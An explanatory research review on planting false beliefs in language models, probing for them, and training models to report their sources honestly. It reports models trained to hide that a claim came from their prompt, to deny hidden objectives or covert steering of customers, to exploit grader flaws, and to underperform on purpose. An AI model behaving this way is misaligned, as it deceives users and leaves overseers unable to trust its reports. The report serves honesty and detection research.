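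Pretraining is unlikely to reward a model for tracking order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that tracking order could improve predictions if documents on the same topic tended to arrive close together, because recent material would then be more relevant. Shuffling the documents removes that advantage. The trace is therefore more likely a by-product of how weights change than something the model learned because it was useful.

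When developers train a model in stages, the time at which it learned a claim can correlate with other facts about the claim's source. If every claim of a certain kind comes at the end of training, a probe that appears to detect that kind may be detecting recency, so studies of implanted claims need to control for recency. But the time of learning can't replace other information about the source. If the novel and the encyclopedia that mention Tarrow Head were in the same batch, even a perfect record of the training order would not distinguish them.

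## Implanted false facts and ordinary knowledge

A language model learns most of what it knows from text that people wrote for many purposes, shown to it in shuffled order. Suppose researchers then train it on thousands of machine-written documents that all support one false claim. The model learns this claim later than the rest of its knowledge, and from text with a different author and style, so if it tracks where its knowledge came from, it should be able to tell the claim apart.

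### Writing a claim into the weights

Synthetic document finetuning is the usual way to plant a claim in a model. Slocum and colleagues start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In the world where cakes are baked at 450°F, for example, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract. A language model lists kinds of documents that such a world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks, then proposes, writes and revises individual documents. The 40,000 documents average about 500 tokens each, so the model under study trains on about 20 million tokens of text that presupposes the claim.

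Training on the synthetic documents alone makes the model mention the claim in answers to loosely related questions. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues add an equal number of ordinary web pages and start each synthetic document with a short marker, which the model reads but is not trained to predict. The model learns to mention the claim after the marker and much less often elsewhere. It still gives the false answer when asked about the subject without the marker.

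Researchers planted 24 false claims of four kinds, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its original training data end.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model knew before |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
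| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | What really happened |
| After the cutoff | Assad's regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing about the event |

For comparison, they also tried to convince the model in two other ways. One was a prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The other was a method that edits the weights directly to replace one association with another.

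### Three tests of belief

A model that repeats a claim may only have learned to recite it. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks (generality), whether it stuck to the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether its activations represented the claim the way they represent true claims (internal representation).

To test how widely the cake model applied the planted claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The maintenance estimate depends on the claim because hotter ovens wear differently. Another model judged whether each response was consistent with the false claim or with the truth. Models trained on documents usually applied the planted claim, though less reliably when it was egregious. Prompted models did so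 too. Directly edited models often picked up one detail without its consequences.

The robustness tests compared models trained on a false claim with models given the claim in a prompt. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model.

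In Qwen3-32B, none of four ways of extending the model's reasoning consistently weakened the planted beliefs, and the model switched between the false and true answers partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

The word "belief" suggests more unity than the models show. The model with the false law of gravity used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify that law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies, so the choice of test matters.

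An implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge mainly when it appears in many contexts and is consistent with the model's earlier training. For direct questions, training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents, but it worked much worse when the model had to apply the claim elsewhere. The claim's plausibility before this training also mattered. It was measured by the probability the model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions, and it explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made almost no difference.

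*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) also found that later training can replace particular facts while leaving a model's overall performance intact. When at least half of the training text on a fact was false, more than 55% of answers changed from correct to false. These changes were concentrated in late layers, and substituting activations there only partly reversed them.

Other researchers have found the effect on behaviour less dependable. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2026), Axel Højmark and Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo Research describe models that recalled a planted fact when asked but did not use it in tasks where it mattered. For example, training a model on documents about European regulators' preference for defensive programming might not affect how it rewrites software unless the documents mention that kind of rewriting. Putting the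 test prompts themselves at the start of the training documents improved recall more than any other intervention, but it damaged some models' ability to chat. This supports the possibility, raised at the start of the report, that training ties a fact to the contexts in which it appeared.

### A probe that looks for planted falsehoods

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 statements that sort things into categories, such as companies and plants. They then applied it to pairs of answers, one true and the other false and planted. On most subjects except the egregious ones, the probe usually classified the planted answer as true and the true one as false.

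The same reversal occurred in prompted models, whose apparent belief collapsed when they were challenged. This fits the earlier evidence that the usual truth directions follow what counts as true in the current text. When the prompt also told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's support for the false answer fell more in prompted models than in trained ones.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any single direction that could expose the planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims together in Llama 3.1 8B and left 20 other subjects untouched. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They call the probe adversarial because its training data includes other planted falsehoods, so it is fitted to whatever distinguishes them from true statements.

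Without the planted true claims, the probe could succeed by recognising that a statement came from recent, machine-written documents, or by detecting training order. Because the true and false claims arrived in the same way, a direction that marked only how or when they arrived would misclassify the true ones. The test is therefore designed to detect falsehood and ignore provenance.

The probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, including the egregious and subtle ones. It missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a linear probe cannot distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge. That is a strong conclusion from one model and one layer, since this training procedure might have missed a direction that separates them.

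The after-cutoff result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the model had never read about the real events and so had learned nothing that contradicted the false version. The researchers had picked surprising events, such as the fall of Assad's regime, and even without training on the false facts, the model often favoured the version in which they did not happen. A truth probe can miss such a claim because the claim agrees with everything else the model has learned. The three earlier events are better evidence because the planted version contradicted what the model had already learned.

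In another experiment, which bears more directly on provenance, Slocum and colleagues trained the probe without the planted true claims, so it could use signs of recent or synthetic training as well as signs of falsehood. The probe then detected more of the false claims about earlier events, so the documents had left some trace of their origin that generalized to claims outside the probe's training set. But it still often classified two of those claims, and all of the after-cutoff claims, as true.

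Even this probe had to separate true from false statements on the untouched subjects, where origin could not help. A direct test would train the probe only to distinguish planted statements from those learned earlier, with equal numbers of true and false statements in each group.

### Hypothetical or merely unusual

To find out what the strict probe had detected, Slocum and colleagues compared a version of its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder and examined the 20 strongest matches. Several were what one would expect of any truth probe, including features for false claims about geography and for conspiracy theories, but others were less obvious.

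One of these features, which pushed the probe towards "false", responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as questions about a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light or the helium needed to lift an elephant. The model may therefore represent planted falsehoods somewhat as it represents things people merely suppose, which would be close to marking whether stored content is fact or supposition. But the feature ranked only fourteenth, and its examples are physically impossible or absurd, as are many of the egregious claims, such as bees that break the sound barrier or lightning that forms perfect triangles. The feature may instead reflect implausibility, which was also a problem in the experiments on fiction.

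Two higher-ranking features pushed the probe towards "true". They responded to what is normal or typical and to cautious, traditional choices. Slocum and colleagues suspect that this comes from the documents, which use words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The claims may look unusual because the documents repeatedly describe them as surprising. This would help the probe only if the documents used such words more often for false claims than for true ones, since the same procedure produced the documents for both.

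A probe's success also doesn't show that the model disbelieves a claim. A person can remember which facts they learned at school and which from a grandmother, and believe both. The subtle claims provide some evidence that a probe can detect a claim the model believes. The strict probe detected them in the smaller model, and the larger model mostly defended them when challenged. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller model had 40 planted claims at once and the larger model had only one.

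### Whether the model can name what it was taught

Slocum and colleagues also told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. If the training had included only the synthetic documents, the models sometimes named the planted subject. But they did so about as often when the question described the recent training as true. They apparently named the subject because they recalled it easily, not because they recognized the claim as false.

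Adding ordinary web pages made such answers rarer, and adding the marker as well almost eliminated them, so the answers are fragile. A model might also give them without any memory of training. The same overtrained models mentioned the subject in answers to other questions, and a model might correctly guess that it was recently trained on a subject from its tendency to bring that subject up.

Training also affected how models judged the documents. The original Llama rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic. After training, it rated documents about the claim planted in it as more realistic, and for some of the plausible claims it rated them as more realistic than genuine web pages. Even when given a document, the model had become worse at recognising what kind of source it was, a confusion that a separate record of the documents' origin might have prevented.

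### Traces of a narrow subject

Researchers who have both versions of a model can find clearer signs of later training. Minder and colleagues compared 33 models before and after training on a narrow subject, 20 of which had learned false claims from synthetic documents. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

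δⱼ = (1/N) Σ (hⱼ,after − hⱼ,before),

where j is the token's position, h is the activation at a middle layer and N is the number of texts. If training had changed only how the model handles cakes, this difference should contain nothing about cakes, because the texts are about other things.

δⱼ contained a lot of information about the training subject. When the researchers translated it into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to that subject at the most informative position. Adding a multiple of δⱼ to the trained model's activations made the model write text like its training documents, even when asked for a joke about a barista. GPT-5 identified the general subject of training in 91% of cases when it had these results and five chances to question both versions of the model. With 50 questions but no access to the activation results, it did so in 39%.

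Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant bias towards baking lowers prediction error. To test this, they replaced the component of the trained model's activation along δ with the original model's, the same kind of swap that Steele and colleagues used on paintings and beliefs. The swap worsened predictions on the synthetic documents in all three models they tested. In two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary web text, so the bias had been harming predictions outside the narrow subject. The third model's predictions on web text did not improve, perhaps because training had changed its activations more widely.

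The trace weakens when training is less narrow. Mixing in one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one small model, mixing in web pages also weakened the planted belief. Training on a moderately narrow field left a fainter trace that was still partly detectable. Broad chat training left little or no such trace, and most ordinary knowledge comes from even more varied text.

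The trace is also unsuitable as a record of provenance. It shows what the last round of training was about, but it appears even on texts unrelated to the planted claim and does not single out that claim when the model uses it. Finding the trace also required a comparison with the earlier version of the model, which the trained model does not have.

### Invented things begin to seem real

If a model kept planted claims apart from its other knowledge, learning one should not change its judgement of unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking whether a named thing is real or fictional, the question Nutter and colleagues had used. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false claim. They then measured separation, which is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for fictional or invented ones. A model that distinguishes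 them perfectly scores 1. The invented things included a mineral called orrenite, paired with the real mineral olivine, and the Ondari River, paired with the real Irrawaddy.

| Comparison | Model | Real things rated real | Unreal things rated real | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| | Trained on one false claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
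| | Trained on many tagged claims | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Real and famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| | Trained on one false claim | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| | Trained on many tagged claims | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |

The rows for one false claim are averages over the 25 copies. Separation between real and invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620, entirely because the copies began to accept invented things as real. They still accepted real things such as olivine. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* similarly reports that planting a false claim in Llama-3 8B left control beliefs largely stable, as measured by probes.

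Famous fiction was much less affected. This fits the suggestion that a model has stored the fact that Hogwarts is fictional, but has only the name's unfamiliarity as evidence that orrenite is. Documents that confidently present made-up effects, experts and institutes could train a model to treat unfamiliar names as usually real, though nobody tested that explanation here. The copies were also trained only on false claims, so the damage may come from training on confident synthetic text in general. Training copies in the same way on true claims would show whether the damage depends on the claims being false.

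Either way, the model applied what it learned from the documents beyond their subject. It would have had less reason to treat orrenite as real if it had stored their content as claims from one doubtful source.

### Training a model not to cite its prompt

The "many tagged claims" in the table come from a different method. Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model that would believe any claim in its prompt, without new training for each claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false claims, placing each document's claim in a special tag in the prompt. They then put a new false claim in the tag and asked the model related questions.

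This model kept more of its ability to recognise invented things, perhaps because the tag marked when the false claims applied. But its training also included ordinary conversations answered by the original model, which would help preserve its other judgements, and the experiment does not separate the two influences.

By contrast, when the original Qwen3-8B followed a false claim in the tag, its response almost always identified the source of the claim. This attribution was correct, but Sutradhar and Roger counted it as a failure because they wanted the model to present the claim as its own knowledge. Their belief rate is the share of responses that follow the claim and never mention the tag or prompt, even in the model's reasoning.

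On simple questions about new claims, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. One trained model was given a claim about Tom Hanks's retirement in its prompt. When asked about his upcoming films, it wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the announcement, presenting text from its prompt as a memory. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went along with tagged claims about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

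Claims about events after the cutoff were among the hardest for the tagged method, although they were the easiest to hide from a probe when Slocum and colleagues planted them in the weights. Both results may have the same explanation, which is that the model has learned nothing about these events before. A planted claim is hard to detect when it contradicts nothing the model learned earlier. But when the claim is in the prompt and the model has learned nothing else about the event, the prompt is its obvious source. Sutradhar and Roger report that their models did attribute such claims to the prompt.

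To reduce how often the model cited its prompt, they added reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a reward. A response to a tagged claim earned a reward of 1 if it treated the claim as true and never named the tag or prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. The training also made the model cite the prompt less on other kinds of question, and on some tests it caught up with models trained on a single claim.

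But the reward was almost the same as the researchers' measure of belief. A model could earn it by coming to treat the claim as knowledge, or by still relying on the prompt but no longer saying so. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge the second possibility, and their other tests don't rule it out. After the reinforcement learning, the model maintained a claim through two rounds of contradiction in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. But it did slightly worse than before on questions that presupposed the real facts, and both versions did worse on these than models trained on a single claim.

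They also looked for signs of unstated disbelief in the model's activations, using a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a mid-layer activation into the words it tends to lead to. At each position, they counted how many of the ten strongest words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for a false claim and 0.007 for a true one. After training on tagged claims, this difference almost disappeared, with averages of 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones.

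This could mean that the model accepted the claims, or that it had stopped checking what the tag contained. A further test fits the second reading at least as well as the first. When the prompt contained simple false statements outside the tag, the trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 of these words, so they still showed some recognition of the falsehoods. When the same statements were inside the tag, the models used almost none of these words. After reinforcement learning, the model more often gave up claims with a stronger sign of falsehood when contradicted (ρ = −0.37), though its answers no longer had to reveal where those claims came from.

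## Consequences for honesty training

Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for no longer naming its prompt as a source. A developer who wants an honest model would instead reward it for saying where its claims come from. How well this works depends on what information the model has about its sources. It also depends on what counts as dishonesty, since a model that states a date from a novel as historical fact may be repeating exactly what it learned.

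### Lying, pretending and being wrong

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition taken from the philosopher Don Fallis, under which speakers lie when they state something they believe to be false. Suppose a model has learned that the lighthouse at Tarrow Head went dark in 1907. The model lies if it can recall 1907 but answers 1912 when someone wants to know the date. It doesn't lie if it writes a ghost story in which the lamp fails in 1850, or plays a keeper who swears that the lamp still burns, because it asserts nothing in its own voice. If the model took the date from a novel and the date is wrong, answering "1907" is an error rather than a lie.

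A model can also give the right date but misreport its source, for example by adding that it read the date in an encyclopedia. This is a lie only if the model has information that contradicts the claim. If it has no information about where it learned the date, it has made up the source, which misleads the listener just as much.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its models, applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. It exempts performative assertions, which both speakers know do not directly express the model's own views. Claude may therefore write a one-sided essay or play a character, and may even lie if the user asks it to. It may also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. The standard for sincere assertions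 is stricter than most people's and rules out even white lies.

None of the constitution's honesty requirements is specifically about sources, but several depend on them. Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and should not convey more confidence than it has. A model that presented a forum rumour as settled fact would fall short of this requirement if anything inside the model marked the claim as a rumour. Claude should also not lie about itself or create false impressions, as it would if it invented a memory of reading a claim in an encyclopedia.

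It can be hard to tell from a transcript whether an assertion is sincere. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a prompt from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK would score the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect the model treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

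A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, which it did not do when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie. Researchers who measure a model's belief in one conversation therefore can't assume that the model will have the same belief in the next.

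### Training a model to describe itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, present a current method for training models to report on themselves. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained each to behave in a known way, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that gave copy i its behaviour, and A the adapter, training lowers the average of

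L(A) = − log p(yᵢ | x; M + Δᵢ + A),

where x is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual habits, and yᵢ is the correct description. All the copies share one adapter, so it can succeed only by making the answer depend on Δᵢ. A second stage of training taught it to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that earlier researchers had trained them to deny. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. Another model had learned to exploit dozens of flaws in the system that scored its answers. It reported 16 of its 52 known behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned their shared goal of getting a high score.

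### Voicing information that is already there

If a model has information about a source but doesn't use it, training may only need to connect that information to the model's answers. The best evidence for this is that very small adapters work. In Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter in a single layer did 68.9% as well as the full adapter. Adding one fixed vector to the activations of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. One vector can't contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so the information must already have been in the models.

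Training a model to admit factual errors can also lead it to admit hidden objectives. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a factual question, correctly in half of them and wrongly in the rest, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave the original and trained models long tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights, and told them not to reveal it. When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and almost never confessed to one it had not been given.

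Models do not necessarily learn to disclose where their answers came from without specific training. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems that included hints, 75% of which were right. The model increasingly followed the hints, even wrong ones, but seldom mentioned them in its reasoning.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found that noticing an influence and disclosing it are separate skills. They inserted words such as "secretly", or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions and recorded whether this changed the answers of two models with 8 billion parameters. After training on labelled examples, the models could often predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, but they still left it out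 of their explanations. Reinforcement learning worked better. It rewarded an explanation for mentioning an insertion that had changed the answer, or for leaving out one that had not. The researchers measured success with the correlation

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

Here a is the number of insertions that changed the answer and appeared in the explanation, b the number that changed the answer but did not appear, c the number that appeared without changing the answer, and d the number that did neither. The correlation rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66.

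These results may not apply to stored facts. The secret objectives and inserted words were in the context, and the adapters reported general behaviours that training had reinforced over many examples. A model may have no information about the source of a single fact to report. Huang and colleagues' small models, for instance, could hardly cite scientific papers when practice at citing was their only preparation. The case for training models to report sources is stronger for coarse distinctions, such as whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory, or in which stage of training a name appeared.

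### Inventing a source

If the information is missing, a reward for naming sources teaches the model to guess. Suppose a correct source earns one point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, naming it earns on average

p − (1 − p)c,

which is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, guessing always pays. If 60% of lighthouse dates in the training data come from encyclopedias, a model with no memory of the source earns most by always naming an encyclopedia, and it will be wrong four times in ten. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. Graders who only check whether a source looks plausible make matters worse, because a convincing invention then earns as much as the truth.

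Introspection adapters provide the closest evidence of this effect. Shenoy and colleagues report that models with an adapter often claim behaviours from its training that they don't have, and that the original Llama does so especially often. In one test, the adapter made models with other hidden behaviours claim to be underperforming on purpose in 15.8% of responses. The rate was 33.0% for two models that had learned to underperform on purpose. Every copy used to train the adapter had a behaviour to report, so the adapter may have learned to always report one.

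Honesty training can avoid teaching false confessions if it includes cases where the model has nothing to admit. Li, Phuong and Tan's examples contained as many correct answers as mistakes, which may explain why false confessions were so rare. It is harder to build such examples for reports about sources, because developers seldom know which document taught a model a given fact. They do know when the fact comes from specially labelled documents, but training on those documents also gives the model the source information it was missing.

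A model can also honestly guess at a source if it makes clear that it is guessing. People often name a probable source this way, and listeners generally understand that they are guessing. A model would be equally honest in saying "Dates like this usually come from reference works," but not in saying "I read it in an encyclopedia."

### Reports that come loose from the model's state

A model might have the right information and still learn to report something else that matches it during training. In Zhou, Sang and colleagues' experiments, a rule that credited a user's suggestion whenever it matched the answer scored nearly as well as the trained models. A model that learned only this rule would give correct reports without using any record of what had influenced it.

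Cheah and colleagues acknowledge another way a model's reports can stop matching what influences its answers. They recorded which insertions changed the model's answers before training and used those labels throughout. As training changes the model, a word that once changed its answer may stop doing so, but training still rewards the model for mentioning it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels. The researchers did not measure how much those decisions had changed.

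A model can also report on a different part of its situation from the one a listener cares about. Li, Phuong and Tan's model admitted its secret objective whether or not it had achieved it, so a listener could learn about its instructions from the admission but not about what it had done. Training also left the model just as able to carry out the objective. Sutradhar and Roger's reward may have changed only what their model said about its sources.

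Direct training is not hopeless, because researchers can test whether a report still depends on the state it describes, as Afendulev and colleagues did. Developers could repeat such a test after each round of training, on cases where simple rules give the wrong answer.

They could also change how the model reaches its answer instead of changing its report. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares ordinary reinforcement learning with several methods designed to make the answer depend on the model's written reasoning. These methods made the answer depend more on the reasoning and less directly on the prompt. If these methods also worked for sources, a document mentioned in the reasoning would more likely be one the model had used.

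### Why fiction sets off lie detectors

A lie detector that reads activations could check a model's reports independently, if it can tell lies from stories. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard probe on Gemma 2 9B. The probe is trained on factual statements that each follow an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and it learns to tell which of the two instructions was given. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

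The probe flagged many harmless examples in which the model was writing fiction, though Natarajan and colleagues give no rate. This may be because "deceptive" in its training meant playing someone who says false things, which is close to what a novelist does. The probe also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

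On one part of MASK, this probe had an AUC of 0.374, so it ranked honest and deceptive answers in the wrong order more often than not. A probe with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the subject of the factual statements explained 2.5%.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on three models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from *Harry Potter*. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said in its usual assistant persona when it had no incentive to lie.

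Most of the probes seemed to work when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But in that setup all the false answers followed a character's prompt and all the true ones followed the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. The table shows AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

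| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answers that break an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
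| New training set by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the model had to answer a question such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. The low scores mean that the older probes usually ranked the false answer as more honest because it followed the prompt. A character's false statement also follows its prompt, which would help to explain why some of these probes failed on the characters. The new probe's training included cases where the prompt called for a wrong answer, labelled by whether the answer was true, so the probe could not learn to detect obedience instead of truth. Even this probe had the most trouble with the fictional characters.

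By Anthropic's standard, a model playing a wizard at a user's request is not lying. The probe is designed to flag the wizard's false statements, which Von Klinski and colleagues accept because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. That makes sense if the danger is a model that drifts into the role of a conspiracy theorist, but it would be a nuisance in a tool for novelists. A detector that follows the character's beliefs would avoid that nuisance but miss the conspiracy theorist. To handle both cases, a detector would also need to detect whether the model is presenting the statement as its own claim. Steele and colleagues' experiments suggest that models represent something of this kind when a text clearly labels its contexts.

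### When the truth seems to disappear

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can fail because of how it was trained, even when the model still represents the truth. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret, either 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reinforcement learning, Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, as if deception had inverted the model's representation of the truth.

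With an ally, though, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. With a rival they are always opposite, and for any probe trained only on ally conversations,

AUC for the required answer = 1 − AUC for the truth.

The same probe therefore had an AUC of 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them.

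The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating truth from the required answer may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the secret, and the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. In versions where the model had to work out the secret, no model deceived reliably enough to be tested. Jayabahu does not claim that earlier probes failed for the same reason. Even so, the result means that a probe's below-chance score doesn't by itself show that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

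### Catching false accounts of one's grounds

Detectors have also struggled with models trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to lie about hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones. Cooney and colleagues also found evidence that some earlier models trained to lie may not have been lying, in which case detectors were right not to flag them.

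Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) did much better with more complex probes and 163,016 training transcripts. In nearly all of these, the false statement contradicted something in the transcript or a well-known fact. The researchers then tested the probes on statements that only the model's own beliefs could show to be false.

One of these tests directly concerns what an answer is based on. The researchers asked models exam questions and kept those on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. They then added an answer key that pointed to a different option, and the model sometimes switched its answer. Next, they asked "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and filled in the reply themselves. A "Yes" was false if the model had switched. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probes identified the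 false replies almost perfectly.

The answer key was in the context in both cases, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the answer matched it, without detecting what the model had relied on. The same Qwen models' own preference between the admitting and the denying reply was also almost perfectly accurate. It therefore seems feasible to detect a false account of what an answer was based on when that basis is in the context, though here the probe added little to what the model could report.

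Something similar holds for politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. The probes had AUCs of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that simply asking a censored model to classify its own answer was a strong method. General honesty training improved on it in one of the two models reported.

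The problem of characters also arose when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users, the model behaved normally. The probe separated the false denials to business customers from honest ones with an AUC of 99.7%. When the model told free users that it had no such goal, the AUC was 75% and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona that talks to free users may "believe" the denial. If so, the same sentence from the same model can be a lie to a business customer but not to a free user, and testing a model in one role gives little assurance about other roles.

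### What developers can do about sources

Labelling training documents with their sources is the only option here that adds missing information to the weights. It is expensive, and most citations in Huang and colleagues' experiments were still wrong. Labels make the most sense for a small collection, such as medical guidelines, where sources matter a great deal and the developer can check the citations.

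Training a model to say what its answer is based on takes less work and is suited to information in the context. A developer can remove a document or a suggestion, see whether the answer changes, and reward reports that match the result. The labels should come from the current model. The examples should include influences that made no difference and cover many kinds of source, because the skill transfers poorly. In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, Llama trained on inserted words reached a correlation of only 0.178 when tested on users' opinions, and the effect did not appear in Qwen.

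With retrieval, the model searches for a document, reads it and cites it. The model then has to keep track of where text in its context came from, which models do much better than tracking the source of stored knowledge, and the reader can open the document. But a citation shows only that a document supports the claim, and the model may have known the answer already. The document may also be poor, and Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models often use sources they can recognise as poor. Retrieval therefore works best with training that teaches a model to reject a poor source even when it has no other.

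Admitting ignorance of the source requires no new information and is usually the most accurate thing a model can say about an isolated fact in its weights. Users would soon ignore this admission if it came with every sentence, so a model should make it mainly when someone asks for a source or when a claim is obscure or has serious consequences. Developers can encourage it by penalizing an invented source more than an admission. When asked about Tarrow Head, a model should look up the date if it has a search tool. Otherwise, it could say that it recalls 1907 but can't tell where it learned this, and that the date needs checking before anyone relies on it.
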